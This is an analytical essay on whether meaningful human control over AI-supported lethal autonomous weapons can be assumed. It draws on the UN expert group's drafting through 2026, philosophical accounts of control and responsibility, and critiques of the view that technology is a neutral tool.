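# Can meaningful human control over AI-supported autonomous weapons be assumed?

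## The weapons and the question

A lethal autonomous weapon system ("autonomous weapon") is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such weapons have existed for decades. More recently, manufacturers have begun to equip them with artificial intelligence (AI), particularly software that has learned from examples to recognise objects in images. Governments disagree about whether these weapons need new law, but they broadly agree that people should keep control of them. Much of the debate uses the term "meaningful human control", which still has no agreed definition. In 2018 the political theorist Elke Schwarz asked whether anyone may assume that people can exercise such control. The answer depends largely on which weapons the question covers.

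Official definitions classify these weapons by what they do. To identify a target is to recognise an object or person as a kind that the weapon may attack, such as a tank. To select it is to choose that particular tank to attack from whatever else is in view, and to engage it is to fire. *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft by the United Nations' Group of Governmental Experts on these weapons (the GGE on LAWS), covers any system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. An earlier draft had only "select and engage", and the word "identify" became one of the most disputed points of the September 2025 session, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a bulletin by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. The word matters because if a person tells a weapon in advance to look for tanks, its owner could claim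 that the person did the identifying and that the weapon falls outside the definition. The December draft prevents this by covering a system even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

The group adopted its final report in September 2026. Shortly before, its chair explained how he understood the definition, in a session for which the United Nations has published an automatic transcript. He read the definition as depending on what a system can do, regardless of its makers' purpose. He also distinguished a group of targets that the people planning an attack have determined themselves, such as one particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses; a weapon that chooses within a class remains an autonomous weapon.

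These differences matter because a strict enough definition leaves no weapons in the category. *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, Enemark's written evidence to a committee of the British Parliament, compared the definitions then in use. Since 2012 the United States has defined an autonomous weapon simply as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adopted similar wording in 2021. The British government instead required a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction". Some weapons already in service meet the American definition, but perhaps no existing machine meets the British one. That made it easy for the Ministry of Defence to give an assurance that it neither operated nor planned to develop any lethal autonomous weapons.

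### Drones, fixed rules and recommendations

A remotely piloted drone is the clearest contrast to an autonomous weapon. A person watches its camera feed from a distance, decides what to attack and fires. Software may handle take-off, landing and navigation, and Enemark sees no serious ethical concern in that as long as people perform the "critical" functions of selecting and engaging targets.

The distinction between automated and autonomous weapons is less clear. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), follows a common engineering usage: an automated system applies fixed "if this, then that" rules, while an autonomous one estimates from its sensor data which course of action is probably best. The functional definitions don't make this distinction. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, surveys a large area until it detects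 an enemy radar signal and then crashes into the source. That rule is simple, but the Harpy selects and engages targets with no link to an operator, so it counts as an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

Autonomy and AI support are therefore separate properties of a weapon. An AI-supported weapon relies on machine-learned functions, such as image recognition, to find, identify, rank or engage targets. Enemark points out that such a weapon is usually not autonomous, since people still perform the remaining functions. Some autonomous weapons use no AI, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in an explainer of November 2026. The South Korean Cheongeom anti-tank missile is reportedly both autonomous and AI-supported. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) cites a description of it as able to capture fixed targets "in case of emergency without operator intervention",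 after training on more than 800,000 image frames.

A decision-support system recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. Armed forces have used such software since the 1970s, at first as hand-built decision trees and now increasingly as models trained on data. Formally, the software is not a weapon, because it only makes recommendations and someone else fires.

In practice the gap between the list and the shot can be very small. Schwarz describes American programmes in which software evaluates sensor data and within seconds suggests a target, which the operator can accept "with the click of a mouse". Two of her cases are Project Maven, which searches drone footage and other sensor data for potential targets, and ATLAS, which the US Army intended for ground vehicles. In both, officials stressed that a person pulls the trigger. If the software determines what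 that person sees, in what order and with what label, and the person has a few seconds to agree, the person has still formally selected the target, but Schwarz thinks this formal answer misses most of what matters. In her analysis, she therefore counts systems as autonomous weapons if they have the capacity to select and engage targets, even if their designers have kept a person in the process. The chair's reading of 2026 is similar, as it also classifies systems by capability.

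Some drones may switch from remote piloting to autonomous operation in mid-flight. Wood and colleagues report that the Ukrainian firm TAF Drones offers a "last mile" module that, according to its maker, keeps a drone on its target after jamming has cut the link to the pilot.

Schwarz's broad scope has a drawback. Wood and colleagues argue that criticism of one type of military AI often fails to transfer to another. Recommendation software can lead people to hand over a grave decision and accept the machine's assessment too readily. With a missile that finds its own target at the end of a flight that people planned, the main worry is whether it is reliable. I think one can accept Schwarz's scope and still take the warning seriously: an experiment on people who approve recommendations is direct evidence about decision-support systems, but applying it to weapons that nobody approves in the moment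 requires a further argument.

### The loop

Writers on the subject describe a person's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. When a person is in the loop, the weapon cannot attack until that person acts. When a person is on the loop, the weapon operates by itself while the person supervises and can step in. When a person is out of the loop, the weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without human intervention.

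The difference between being on the loop and out of the loop is one of degree. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving in a given area. A commander can switch the gun off but hardly supervises each shot. The entry therefore classes it as out of the loop, along with the US Navy's Phalanx gun and Israel's Iron Dome, because humans cannot monitor these machines and react fast enough to keep pace. The terms are also used inconsistently, so it is safer to ask what the person can do, and when, than to rely on the label. Schwarz, for example, describes the person in Project Maven as "on the loop" although that person triggers every lethal action, which would put them in the loop by the definitions above.

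### One engagement, from sensor to shot

For an armoured vehicle with target-recognition software similar to ATLAS, developers choose the training images and the classes that the software can tell apart. Before the vehicle moves, commanders decide where it will go, for how long, and what kinds of object it may attack. If the weapon is fully autonomous, these may be the last human decisions apart from switching it on.

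In the field, the vehicle's cameras and other sensors record the scene, and the software locates and classifies objects in it. The software then makes a recommendation, which for ATLAS was a list of "objects of interest" from which the operator chooses. According to Schwarz, the crew, not the ATLAS software, judged whether an object was hostile. The army's goal was to acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than a crew could by hand. Before firing, the operator can reject the list, look again through another sensor or ask someone. Enemark calls one version of this a "green-light" arrangement, in which the default is not to attack and a person has to approve any attack.

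Without that step, the list goes straight to the fire controls. The person can then only veto an attack, and only if the weapon has a working link and an abort function and there is time to use it. The Harpy does not need a link, and Enemark notes that it apparently cannot always be called off if people come near the radar it is diving at.

Every step after classification depends on a numerical score. Developers train a classifier on many labelled images by adjusting its internal values until its outputs match the labels as often as possible. Given a new image, a simple classifier uses layers of arithmetic to reduce the pixels to one raw value *z* for each class. It then converts these values into scores that add up to one. The score for a class is *e* to the power of its *z*, divided by the sum of the same expression over all classes. If the raw values for "tank", "lorry" and "tractor" are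 3, 1 and 0, the scores are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. A threshold determines whether the system acts on a score. At a threshold of 0.8, the system lists the object as a tank, and an autonomous weapon may fire on it. At 0.9, nothing happens. The outcome for the same scene therefore depends on a setting that somebody chose, perhaps months earlier, knowing that a low threshold flags more tractors as tanks and a high one misses more tanks.

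A score of 0.84 can be read as "84 per cent certain" only if tests in similar conditions have shown the software to be right about that often. The score measures how well an image fits patterns in the training images, and those patterns may be the wrong ones. Schwarz cites a network that told wolves from dogs by the background, because the wolves in its pictures tended to stand on snow and the dogs on grass. A simple classifier of this kind also cannot abstain, so if it is shown a school bus, it will still divide a total score of one among tank, lorry and tractor.

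Some systems use data other than images. Wood and colleagues describe Lavender, a database that the Israeli military has used, as combining phone and messaging records, social media connections and changes of address into a risk score for each person. The system ranks people by score and flags the highest for possible lethal action. Public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, and Israel maintains that a human operator must approve any lethal action. Lavender is therefore a decision-support system under the definitions used here, but formal approval is little evidence of who selected the target. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) refers to growing reports that autonomous weapons are already in use, but here too, public information often does not establish what a person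 did in a given attack.

### Three rules and a treaty

The law of war, which lawyers call international humanitarian law, applies no matter who fires or by what means. Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be a mistake.

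A classifier's score bears on only part of this. It may help with distinction when the target is a tank, but when the target is a person, Enemark objects that detecting the shape of a rifle falls far short of judging who is carrying it and why. Proportionality requires somebody to weigh civilian lives against a military gain, and the two have no common unit that would let a machine or a person calculate the answer.

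States negotiate about autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. The CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents can hold up what most members want. In November 2026, the members gave the expert group two more years without settling whether the outcome will be legally binding.

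### What Schwarz asked

In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Schwarz asked whether we can "readily assume that we are well equipped to retain meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons, especially those that draw on AI, if digital technology shapes how its users think and decide. She answered "I am doubtful" and gave three reasons for worry: people reason poorly alongside computers, they cannot see how the system reaches its results, and they have too little time.

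Doubts about human control over AI-supported autonomous weapons can lead to three claims of different strength. The weakest is that nobody may presume control without evidence. Whoever fields a weapon must then show that its operators can control it. This claim would hold even if many weapons passed that test, because it concerns who has to prove control. A stronger claim is that AI usually weakens control. Settling this empirically would require comparing operators with and without the software on how often they catch a wrong recommendation, what they know about the target, and how many seconds they get. The strongest claim is that control over these weapons is impossible. Defending it requires an argument that covers every weapon in every setting, and a single clear case of adequate control would refute it.

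Schwarz's wording moves between these. She asks what we may assume. Later in the post she writes that control "might be more elusive" than the debate suggests, and in the last sentence that moral agency "inevitably atrophies", which is much stronger than doubt. The 2021 article keeps the brackets around the "im" in "(im)possibility" and argues that the technology "progressively" closes the space for moral agency, which is a claim about degree and can be measured.

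## What makes human control meaningful

Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and the law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, when it called for such control over individual attacks. Diplomats already used other terms for the human role. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes a comparison of the terms by Kerstin Vignard of the UN's disarmament research institute. She found talk of the "loop" ambiguous and the word "judgment" rather passive. She thought "control" was more precise and that "meaningful" drew attention to the quality of that control.

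In 2015 the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed three requirements for meaningful human control. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the setting to ensure that the attack is lawful. Designers must have tested the weapon, and the armed forces must have trained its operators, so that control is effective. Horowitz and Scharre's example of failure was a person who pushes a button by reflex when a light goes on.

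Roff, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper that she and Richard Moyes of Article 36 wrote for diplomats in April 2016, starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, has no control in any substantive sense. The premise about the button does most of the work, since without it any weapon with a trigger would pass. Roff and Moyes then list what improves human control over a technology:

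- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves as expected within known limits, fails safely when it breaks, and lets its user find out which goals and reasoning led to an action.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the setting in which it will operate.
- A person starts the process while the information behind that decision is still current, and there is some means of intervening in time.
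- Identifiable people answer for what happens, and know beforehand that they will.

Roff and Moyes interpret the condition on intervention loosely, accepting that another system may intervene and that "timely" may mean anything from picoseconds to days. They are much stricter about what people must control. They infer from the rule of precautions in attack that a person has to exercise judgement over each attack. On their view, a general who orders a campaign does not by that order control the attacks within it, and a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order.

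How much the law rules out depends on how large a single attack can be, which the law does not specify. One attack can involve several shots at several objects. If a weapon searches a province for a day and hits every vehicle of a certain type, its owner may call the whole day a single attack, and one decision in the morning would then cover everything. Roff and Moyes see this as a reason to require human control separately. A promise to obey the law offers less protection if new technology can broaden what the law's terms cover.

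### Too vague to fail?

An obvious complaint is that "meaningful human control" is too loosely worded a test for any weapon to fail. Every armed force believes that its own control is meaningful, and a manufacturer that puts an "accept" button on a screen can claim the same. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that lawmakers and engineers do not know which rules or design guidelines follow from the principle. The list by Roff and Moyes only partly helps, because each item on it is a matter of degree. They ask for "sufficient" predictability, information and accountability, and leave politics to decide how much is enough.

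Roff and Moyes reply that they left the word "meaningful" open on purpose. They use "human control" and "meaningful human control" as synonyms, and include the adjective only to signal that states still have to agree on how much control is needed. Governments that could not agree on a ban, or even on what autonomy is, could at least start from something they all favoured.

This explains well why the phrase spread, but it is a weaker defence of using the phrase as a standard. Some cases clearly fail even a vague standard, such as a person who presses a button in response to a signal she does not understand. Most real cases lie somewhere between her and a marksman who has watched his target for an hour. The phrase alone does not determine whether control in those cases is meaningful, and ten years of talks have not produced an agreed threshold.

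### The wording in the United Nations text

Diplomats have meanwhile moved away from the word "meaningful". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists a discussion of "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" among the side events of the September 2026 session. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead.

That draft does not define the phrase. It states that the purpose of human control is to keep the use and effects of these weapons within international law, and it lists measures that states "should" take. Under these measures, a responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations. Those responsible limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements so that they can anticipate and control the effects. The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters,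 for instance by learning during the mission, without human intervention. States also train operators and take steps against automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and neglect evidence against it.

The draft has some counterpart to most of the conditions that Roff and Moyes listed, but two details make it more permissive. It requires that people be able to deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon have a mechanism such as self-destruction, so a weapon that nobody can recall may still comply. It also limits the number of engagements that a weapon may undertake autonomously, which implies that the weapon may undertake several without a human decision between them.

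By July 2026, a later draft required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep these requirements. The ICRC also wanted to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it carries soldiers. If the soldiers get off after the commander launches the weapon but before it strikes, her information is out of date and the bus is no longer a lawful target.

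The group's chair softened the draft on 3 September. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that an understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would instead ensure that the matter "can be understood". This small change in wording sets a lower standard than Roff and Moyes, who had asked for a user who does understand the weapon. A weapon could meet the new standard if somebody could understand it given the manual and enough time, even if its user does not.

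Further cuts followed before the group adopted its report on the night of 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch, the final version retains human control and judgement as necessary for complying with international law, but drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* adds that the text is non-binding and that Washington had sought flexibility on the exercise of human judgement. The term "context-appropriate" was probably cut too, since Türkiye's delegate referred only to "control and human judgment" in a United Nations transcript from hours before the adoption, and the chair used nearly the same words when he presented the report the following week.

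The chair's summary, in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, suggests that the lost requirements partly survive. He mentioned a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances. That requirement concerns what the weapon will do, which a commander might know from trials without knowing how the software reaches its results.

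### Guidance control and regulative control

Philosophers studied control long before anyone applied the word to weapons. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza asked what kind of control people need to be morally responsible for their actions. They distinguished regulative control, which is the power to bring about a different outcome, from guidance control, which is acting from one's own decision-making mechanism when that mechanism responds to reasons.

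One of Fischer and Ravizza's examples is a driving-school car with two sets of controls. The learner turns right because she wants to, but if she had tried to go left, the instructor would have used his own controls to make the car turn right anyway. She has guidance control of the car, even though she could not have made it go anywhere else. Fischer and Ravizza held that guidance control is enough for responsibility.

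Their test of whether a mechanism responds to reasons keeps the mechanism fixed and varies the reasons. As Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven summarise the condition, a person given strong reasons to act or to refrain can recognise them and bring herself to follow them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. An agoraphobic who sees somebody in need of help across the street recognises the reason to go out but can't act on it. The mechanism must also be the person's own. She must see that her decisions affect the world and that others may have moral reactions to her because of this, and her evidence must support both beliefs. Somebody who settles an important matter by tossing a coin still owns the result, because she chose to rely on the coin.

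Suppose an operator watches a rocket launcher through a camera for twenty minutes, checks that no civilians are near and approves a strike. The software would have fired ten seconds later even if she had refused. She has guidance control over her decision, because she would have refused if she had seen a family beside the launcher, but she has no regulative control over the strike, because refusing would not have stopped it. On Fischer and Ravizza's view she can be responsible for what she did. That seems right, because she approved the strike for her own reasons and did not know the software would have fired anyway.

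Yet hardly anyone would say that the army that fielded this system had kept human control over it. People want control over weapons partly to know whom to blame and partly to stop wrongful attacks. Guidance control serves the first aim, but stopping wrongful attacks requires that somebody's refusal make a difference. Schwarz also uses Fischer and Ravizza's distinction in her account of the operator's moral agency.

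### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt guidance control to weapons by expanding the decision mechanism beyond one person's mental processes to include the software, the sensors and the people who build and use them. They then set two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

Their tracking condition replaces responsiveness to reasons. It requires the whole system to respond demonstrably to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the effect. They take the idea from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false, and would still have believed it in slightly different circumstances in which it was true. Applied to a targeting system, this means that the system would register children if they were at the target, and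 would not if there were none. The system must follow reasons as well as facts, so if the presence of children gives the commander a reason to call off the attack, the system's behaviour has to change accordingly.

A good record in trials is therefore not enough to show tracking. The classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them gave correct answers on its pictures, but it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking concerns what a system would do in situations that have not occurred, so evidence for it has to come from tests that deliberately vary the situation. A probabilistic system can pass such tests, but somebody has to decide how reliable it must be.

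The launcher that would have fired anyway fails this condition, provided that the operator's reasons are among the relevant ones. The enlarged account counts the hidden command to fire as part of the mechanism, so the mechanism does not respond to her reasons. The account therefore rules out this case, whereas requiring only guidance control over her own decision did not.

Tracing replaces ownership with the requirement that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system understands, or is in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may have legitimate moral reactions to her because of those effects. The idea comes from cases such as that of a drunk driver, who can't control the car when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive.

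The tracing condition requires a single person to understand both what the weapon can do and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly how limited a weapon is but think its use is the commander's business, and commanders who accept responsibility for its use but overestimate what the weapon can do. Everyone acts in good faith, and together they have all the necessary knowledge. But no one person has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

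Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. Peter Asaro, a philosopher who has long opposed autonomous weapons, argues that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda argued instead that commanders keep control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they deploy the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that humans can exercise control at a distance in space and time.

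Suppose, for example, that a ship's gun shoots down incoming missiles without anyone approving the shots. The captain switches it on in open sea, in a sector she has checked for civilian aircraft and keeps clear. In varied trials, the gun has not fired on airliners, helicopters or flares. She knows what it can and cannot do and that she will be held responsible for it. This meets both the tracking and tracing conditions. Much of her control comes from choosing where to use the gun. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest that driverless cars that can't cope with cyclists could be given lanes where no cyclists ride.

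They are not describing current weapons here. They judge that a robot of 2018 that started attacks without supervision in an unstructured setting would have failed. They also reject Roorda's assumption that existing procedures will be enough. Before using such a weapon, a commander would have to assess, among other things, whether it can obey the law in that particular place, whether an enemy could tamper with its software, how well her staff have been trained, and whether they could switch it off immediately. An official duty to assess all this doesn't give her the ability to do it. They conclude that meaningful control over highly autonomous weapons is conceptually possible, given technical and institutional progress that they thought had yet to be made.

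### Four cases

A landmine is about as predictable as a machine can be, since it explodes when something presses on it hard enough. But nobody can predict who will step on it, possibly years after the soldiers have left. The mine fails the condition of timely action because it stays active while the information behind the decision to lay it goes out of date. It also fails to track the facts that matter, because it responds to a child's weight just as it does to a soldier's. The tracing condition may well be met, since the soldier who laid the mine can fully understand what it does.

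The mine example also raises a difficulty for the account. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it, because the weapon serves her reasons, even though they are bad. They want to hold her culpable, and they stress that a weapon under control may still cause wrongful harm. By the same reasoning, a commander who lays mines to keep everyone out, including civilians, controls her mines. But their definition requires the weapon's behaviour to change when the relevant reasons change, and the mines will go on exploding even if she regrets her decision a month later. It would be simpler to say that she is to blame for giving up control.

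To use a heat-seeking missile, a fighter pilot typically identifies an aircraft, points the missile's sensor at it and fires. The missile then steers itself towards the heat of the engine. Many such missiles cannot be recalled, and a flare or another engine may draw them off course. But the pilot chose this aircraft for reasons she could state, and the flight lasts only seconds, so the facts have little time to change. She can also check the sky around the target before she fires. If she does, she has meaningful control on any of the accounts above, unless one insists on the power to intervene after launch. That condition would also exclude bullets and artillery shells. Roff and Moyes list as an open question how far present practice, with its existing limits, should set the standard for future weapons.

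A loitering munition such as the Harpy flies for longer than the missile and searches a larger area. At launch, nobody has chosen a particular radar or knows what will be next to the one it finds. The Harpy tracks one relevant fact, the radar signal, and will dive even if the radar stands beside a clinic. Roff and Moyes observe that commanders are less able to predict outcomes as the area grows, the search lengthens and the surroundings become more complex. A commander might still know enough for meaningful control if the Harpy searches a stretch of desert that scouts have just checked, but not if it searches a city for several hours. Whether control of this weapon is meaningful therefore depends on the mission. For loitering munitions that send video to an operator and wait for her approval, the problem is instead the quality of that approval.

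Suppose that software marks a vehicle as hostile and an operator has two seconds to accept or reject the target. She has regulative control because rejecting the target prevents the attack, but her guidance control is doubtful. Two seconds may be long enough to notice that the vehicle is a school bus, but not to find out who is in a lorry. If she would have approved the attack whether the lorry carried soldiers or farm workers, her decision does not respond to the reasons that matter most.

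The time limit alone does not show whether the strike is under meaningful human control. An operator who has already followed the lorry for an hour may need only two seconds to confirm what she knows. And on Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, the strike could be under meaningful human control even if her approval is worthless, as long as the system tracks the relevant reasons and a commander further up understands the system and accepts responsibility. The operator's click would then add nothing to that control, and an army trying to prove control would need to point to the commander instead.

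### Control that varies with the task

The ship's gun and the lorry suggest that the same amount of human involvement can be more than enough in one place and far too little in another. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini argue that no single level of control suits every weapon and use, and that the required level should depend on the weapon and where an armed force uses it.

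One account of meaningful human control uses a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the strictest level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the next three levels, human control decreases: a person chooses from targets that a program suggests, only approves a target that the program has selected, or has a limited time to veto it. At the last level, the program attacks with no human involvement. On this account, people must be able to do three jobs wherever a weapon falls on the scale. They must act as a fail-safe, so that a malfunction does not become an indiscriminate attack. They must be placed so that the law can hold them responsible. They must also, as moral agents, keep making the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

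The strict levels of human control apply by default because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States may agree internationally on a list of exceptions if they are all convinced that less control is enough for those uses. Defending a ship against incoming missiles is a natural candidate for the list, unlike striking vehicles near a village after a two-second human approval.

The UN's phrase "context-appropriate" was similar but had no default or list, so each state could decide for itself what a context called for. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme a weapon can fail to comply, because its owner has to find it on the list or use the strict level. But the list must describe settings precisely, and settings change. A gun that states have approved for the open sea may be just as active when the ship enters a harbour. The scheme therefore depends as much on someone noticing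 the change and switching to a stricter mode as it does on the treaty.

### Legal and moral control

A military lawyer who asks whether people control a weapon will look for a chain of command, a legal review, test results, limits on area and duration, and a named person who approved its use. An outsider can check all of these. They also help assign responsibility. According to another United Nations transcript, a delegate at the September session wanted to keep "human control" in the text because it is needed to determine who would be legally responsible for a war crime.

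Schwarz instead asks whether anyone involved exercises moral agency, which means recognising that they face a moral choice, judging it for themselves and taking responsibility for it. Either kind of control can exist without the other. In the case of the lorry, lawyers may have reviewed the system, commanders may have set its limits, and the lorry may really have been carrying soldiers. The strike would then be lawful, and the operator's name would be on file, but still no one may have considered whether these particular people should die. The commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon, by contrast, breaks the law as a moral agent who understands her choice.

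Legal responsibility requires some real control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. If a state names a responsible officer who has none of these, it treats the officer unfairly, and a court may refuse to convict. But these conditions fall short of what Schwarz wants, because an officer can know what a weapon does, intend the strike and have every opportunity to refuse, yet still treat the matter as a technical one.

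A defender of autonomous weapons can answer that war has never met Schwarz's standard for each shot. Artillery crews fire at coordinates and rarely see whom they hit. If anyone makes the moral decision, it is the person who chose the coordinates. Tracing allows the same for autonomous weapons, since the person with the moral understanding can be a commander or a designer, well before the attack. Asaro would reply that judging a class of vehicles in advance is not the same as judging the people in one of them hours later. The artillery comparison weakens this reply but doesn't defeat it, because the person who chose the coordinates at least chose a place and a time. Schwarz also suspects that the technology has already influenced how the planner thinks about targets before any weapon is launched.

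## Whether technology is a neutral tool

Schwarz's suspicion about the planner conflicts with the instrumental view, the usual way of thinking about tools, and her case for doubting human control starts by rejecting that view. It holds that technology is a neutral tool that its users fully direct. On this view, a general decides what she wants to achieve and picks a weapon that will achieve it. An AI-supported weapon may be faster than the alternatives, but it doesn't affect what she wants, what she notices, or how she weighs civilian lives against a military gain. Schwarz thinks much of the public debate about autonomous weapons accepts this view, knowingly or not.

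Schwarz takes her definition of the instrumental theory from the philosopher Andrew Feenberg, who set it out in order to criticise it. In this theory, "technologies are 'tools' standing ready to serve the purposes of users", and all the values come from the users. Another philosopher, David Gunkel, explains that this is attractive in practice because it holds the person who uses the tool accountable, as most people expect. If a rifle does only what the rifleman makes it do, a court knows whom to question about a shot. The theory also helps legislators, because a rule has to apply to somebody who can obey it and whom the state can punish for breaking it, and a weapon cannot obey rules or be punished. Schwarz accepts that the view is practical, and that it is reasonable to assume people control the rifles or tanks they operate.

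She finds the same assumption in some philosophical work on just war. In a typical thought experiment, a person has a flame thrower or a ray gun, or stands beside a runaway trolley, and the question is what that person may do. In such cases, the person's judgement is complete before they pick up the weapon, and the weapon does not affect it.

If technology is a neutral tool, there is always a person to blame, but that person may have had little control. In *Engineering Moral Failure?*, her chapter of *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025), Schwarz discusses a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. Engineers had built in a braking delay for passenger comfort, the software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and the driver was not watching the road. The driver faced a criminal charge, but the company did not. Yet according to Schwarz,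 decades of research suggest that it is nearly impossible for a person to keep watching the road while a machine drives.

Armed forces also apply the instrumental view inconsistently. American officials insist that a person makes the decision to kill, but an army engineer quoted by Schwarz compared ATLAS, the target-recognition software for ground vehicles, to "an extra soldier in the tank". DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described the AI in one of its programmes as "a true partner". These may be only figures of speech, but they liken the AI to someone whose advice people take partly on trust, rather than to a tool such as a rifle.

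### Telephones, guns and scans

Schwarz argues instead that technology has a social power, meaning that it can shape its users' aims, practices and frames for making decisions. Her example in the 2018 post for the ICRC's blog is the telephone. The description "a tool for speaking to somebody elsewhere" fits a landline fairly well. A smartphone can do the same job, but it also draws its owner's attention all day, and people who carry one come to expect new things of themselves and each other. Someone who used to return calls in the evening may now feel rude if she leaves a message unanswered for two hours, an effect she did not seek when she bought the phone.

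Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication), had worked on military applications and raised similar worries about military machines. In a 1960 article for *Science*, he warned that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations and so become both effective and dangerous. Joining people to such machines, he wrote, meant joining "two agencies essentially foreign to each other", which work at very different speeds. Schwarz draws on two of his points. One is that a person may learn too late that she should have switched off a fast machine, like a driver who sees the wall only after hitting it. The other is that being able to change a machine's course does not prevent disaster if people lack the information they need to know when to do so. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, an operator with an abort button has regulative control, but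 she may not know when to press it.

Both of those points are compatible with the instrumental view, since any tool can be too fast or too obscure for its user. Wiener's other fear conflicts with that view because it involves users who stop asking questions they used to ask. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which Schwarz also quotes in her chapter for Bächle and Bareis, he worried that people would hand difficult decisions to machines "without too much inquiry as to the motives and principles behind these".

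The literary theorist N. Katherine Hayles describes this kind of influence more generally. In what she calls a "cognitive assemblage", people and technical systems are connected so that the decisions of each affect the others, partly below the level of conscious thought. One of her examples is the digital personal assistant, which does some of its users' remembering and route-finding and makes them behave more alike. Schwarz argues that an AI-supported weapon is also an assemblage, made up of sensors, networks, software, a weapons platform and people. Since the operator is one of its interacting parts, Schwarz thinks it is misleading to picture the operator steering the system from outside.

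Bruno Latour, a French philosopher and sociologist, made a similar argument about guns in the 1990s. Some gun control campaigners say that guns kill people, as if the weapon could turn a peaceful citizen into a killer. Their opponents answer that people kill people. These opponents accept that guns play a part in shootings, a course text by FutureLearn explains, but see a gun as an efficient way of doing something the gunman could have done by other means. Latour rejected both positions. *A Feel for Things*, an essay on firearms, summarises his view that the killing comes from the person and the gun together. He called the gun a "mediator", which helps determine how an aim is carried out and may change the aim, as opposed to an "intermediary", which passes the aim on unaltered. For example, a man who goes to a quarrel meaning to hurt somebody may become willing to kill because he has a gun.

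Schwarz agrees with Latour only partly. She writes that artefacts have an "agentic capacity" and that agency is distributed across a system, but she insists that moral agency falls entirely to the human, because only people can feel pity or take responsibility. These views are consistent as long as one distinguishes influencing a decision from answering for it. The gun influences what the man does, but he alone has to answer for it. Schwarz worries that an AI-supported weapon increases this influence without relieving anyone of responsibility.

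In *Materializing Morality* (2006), the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek starts from the idea that a technology contains a "script" for its users' behaviour. He argues that because technologies help to shape what people do, they give material answers to the ethical question of how to act, and engineers do "ethics by other means" whether they intend to or not. For example, a targeting screen that treats an operator's silence as consent gives a different answer to the question of when to attack than one that treats it as refusal, even if the operators have identical orders.

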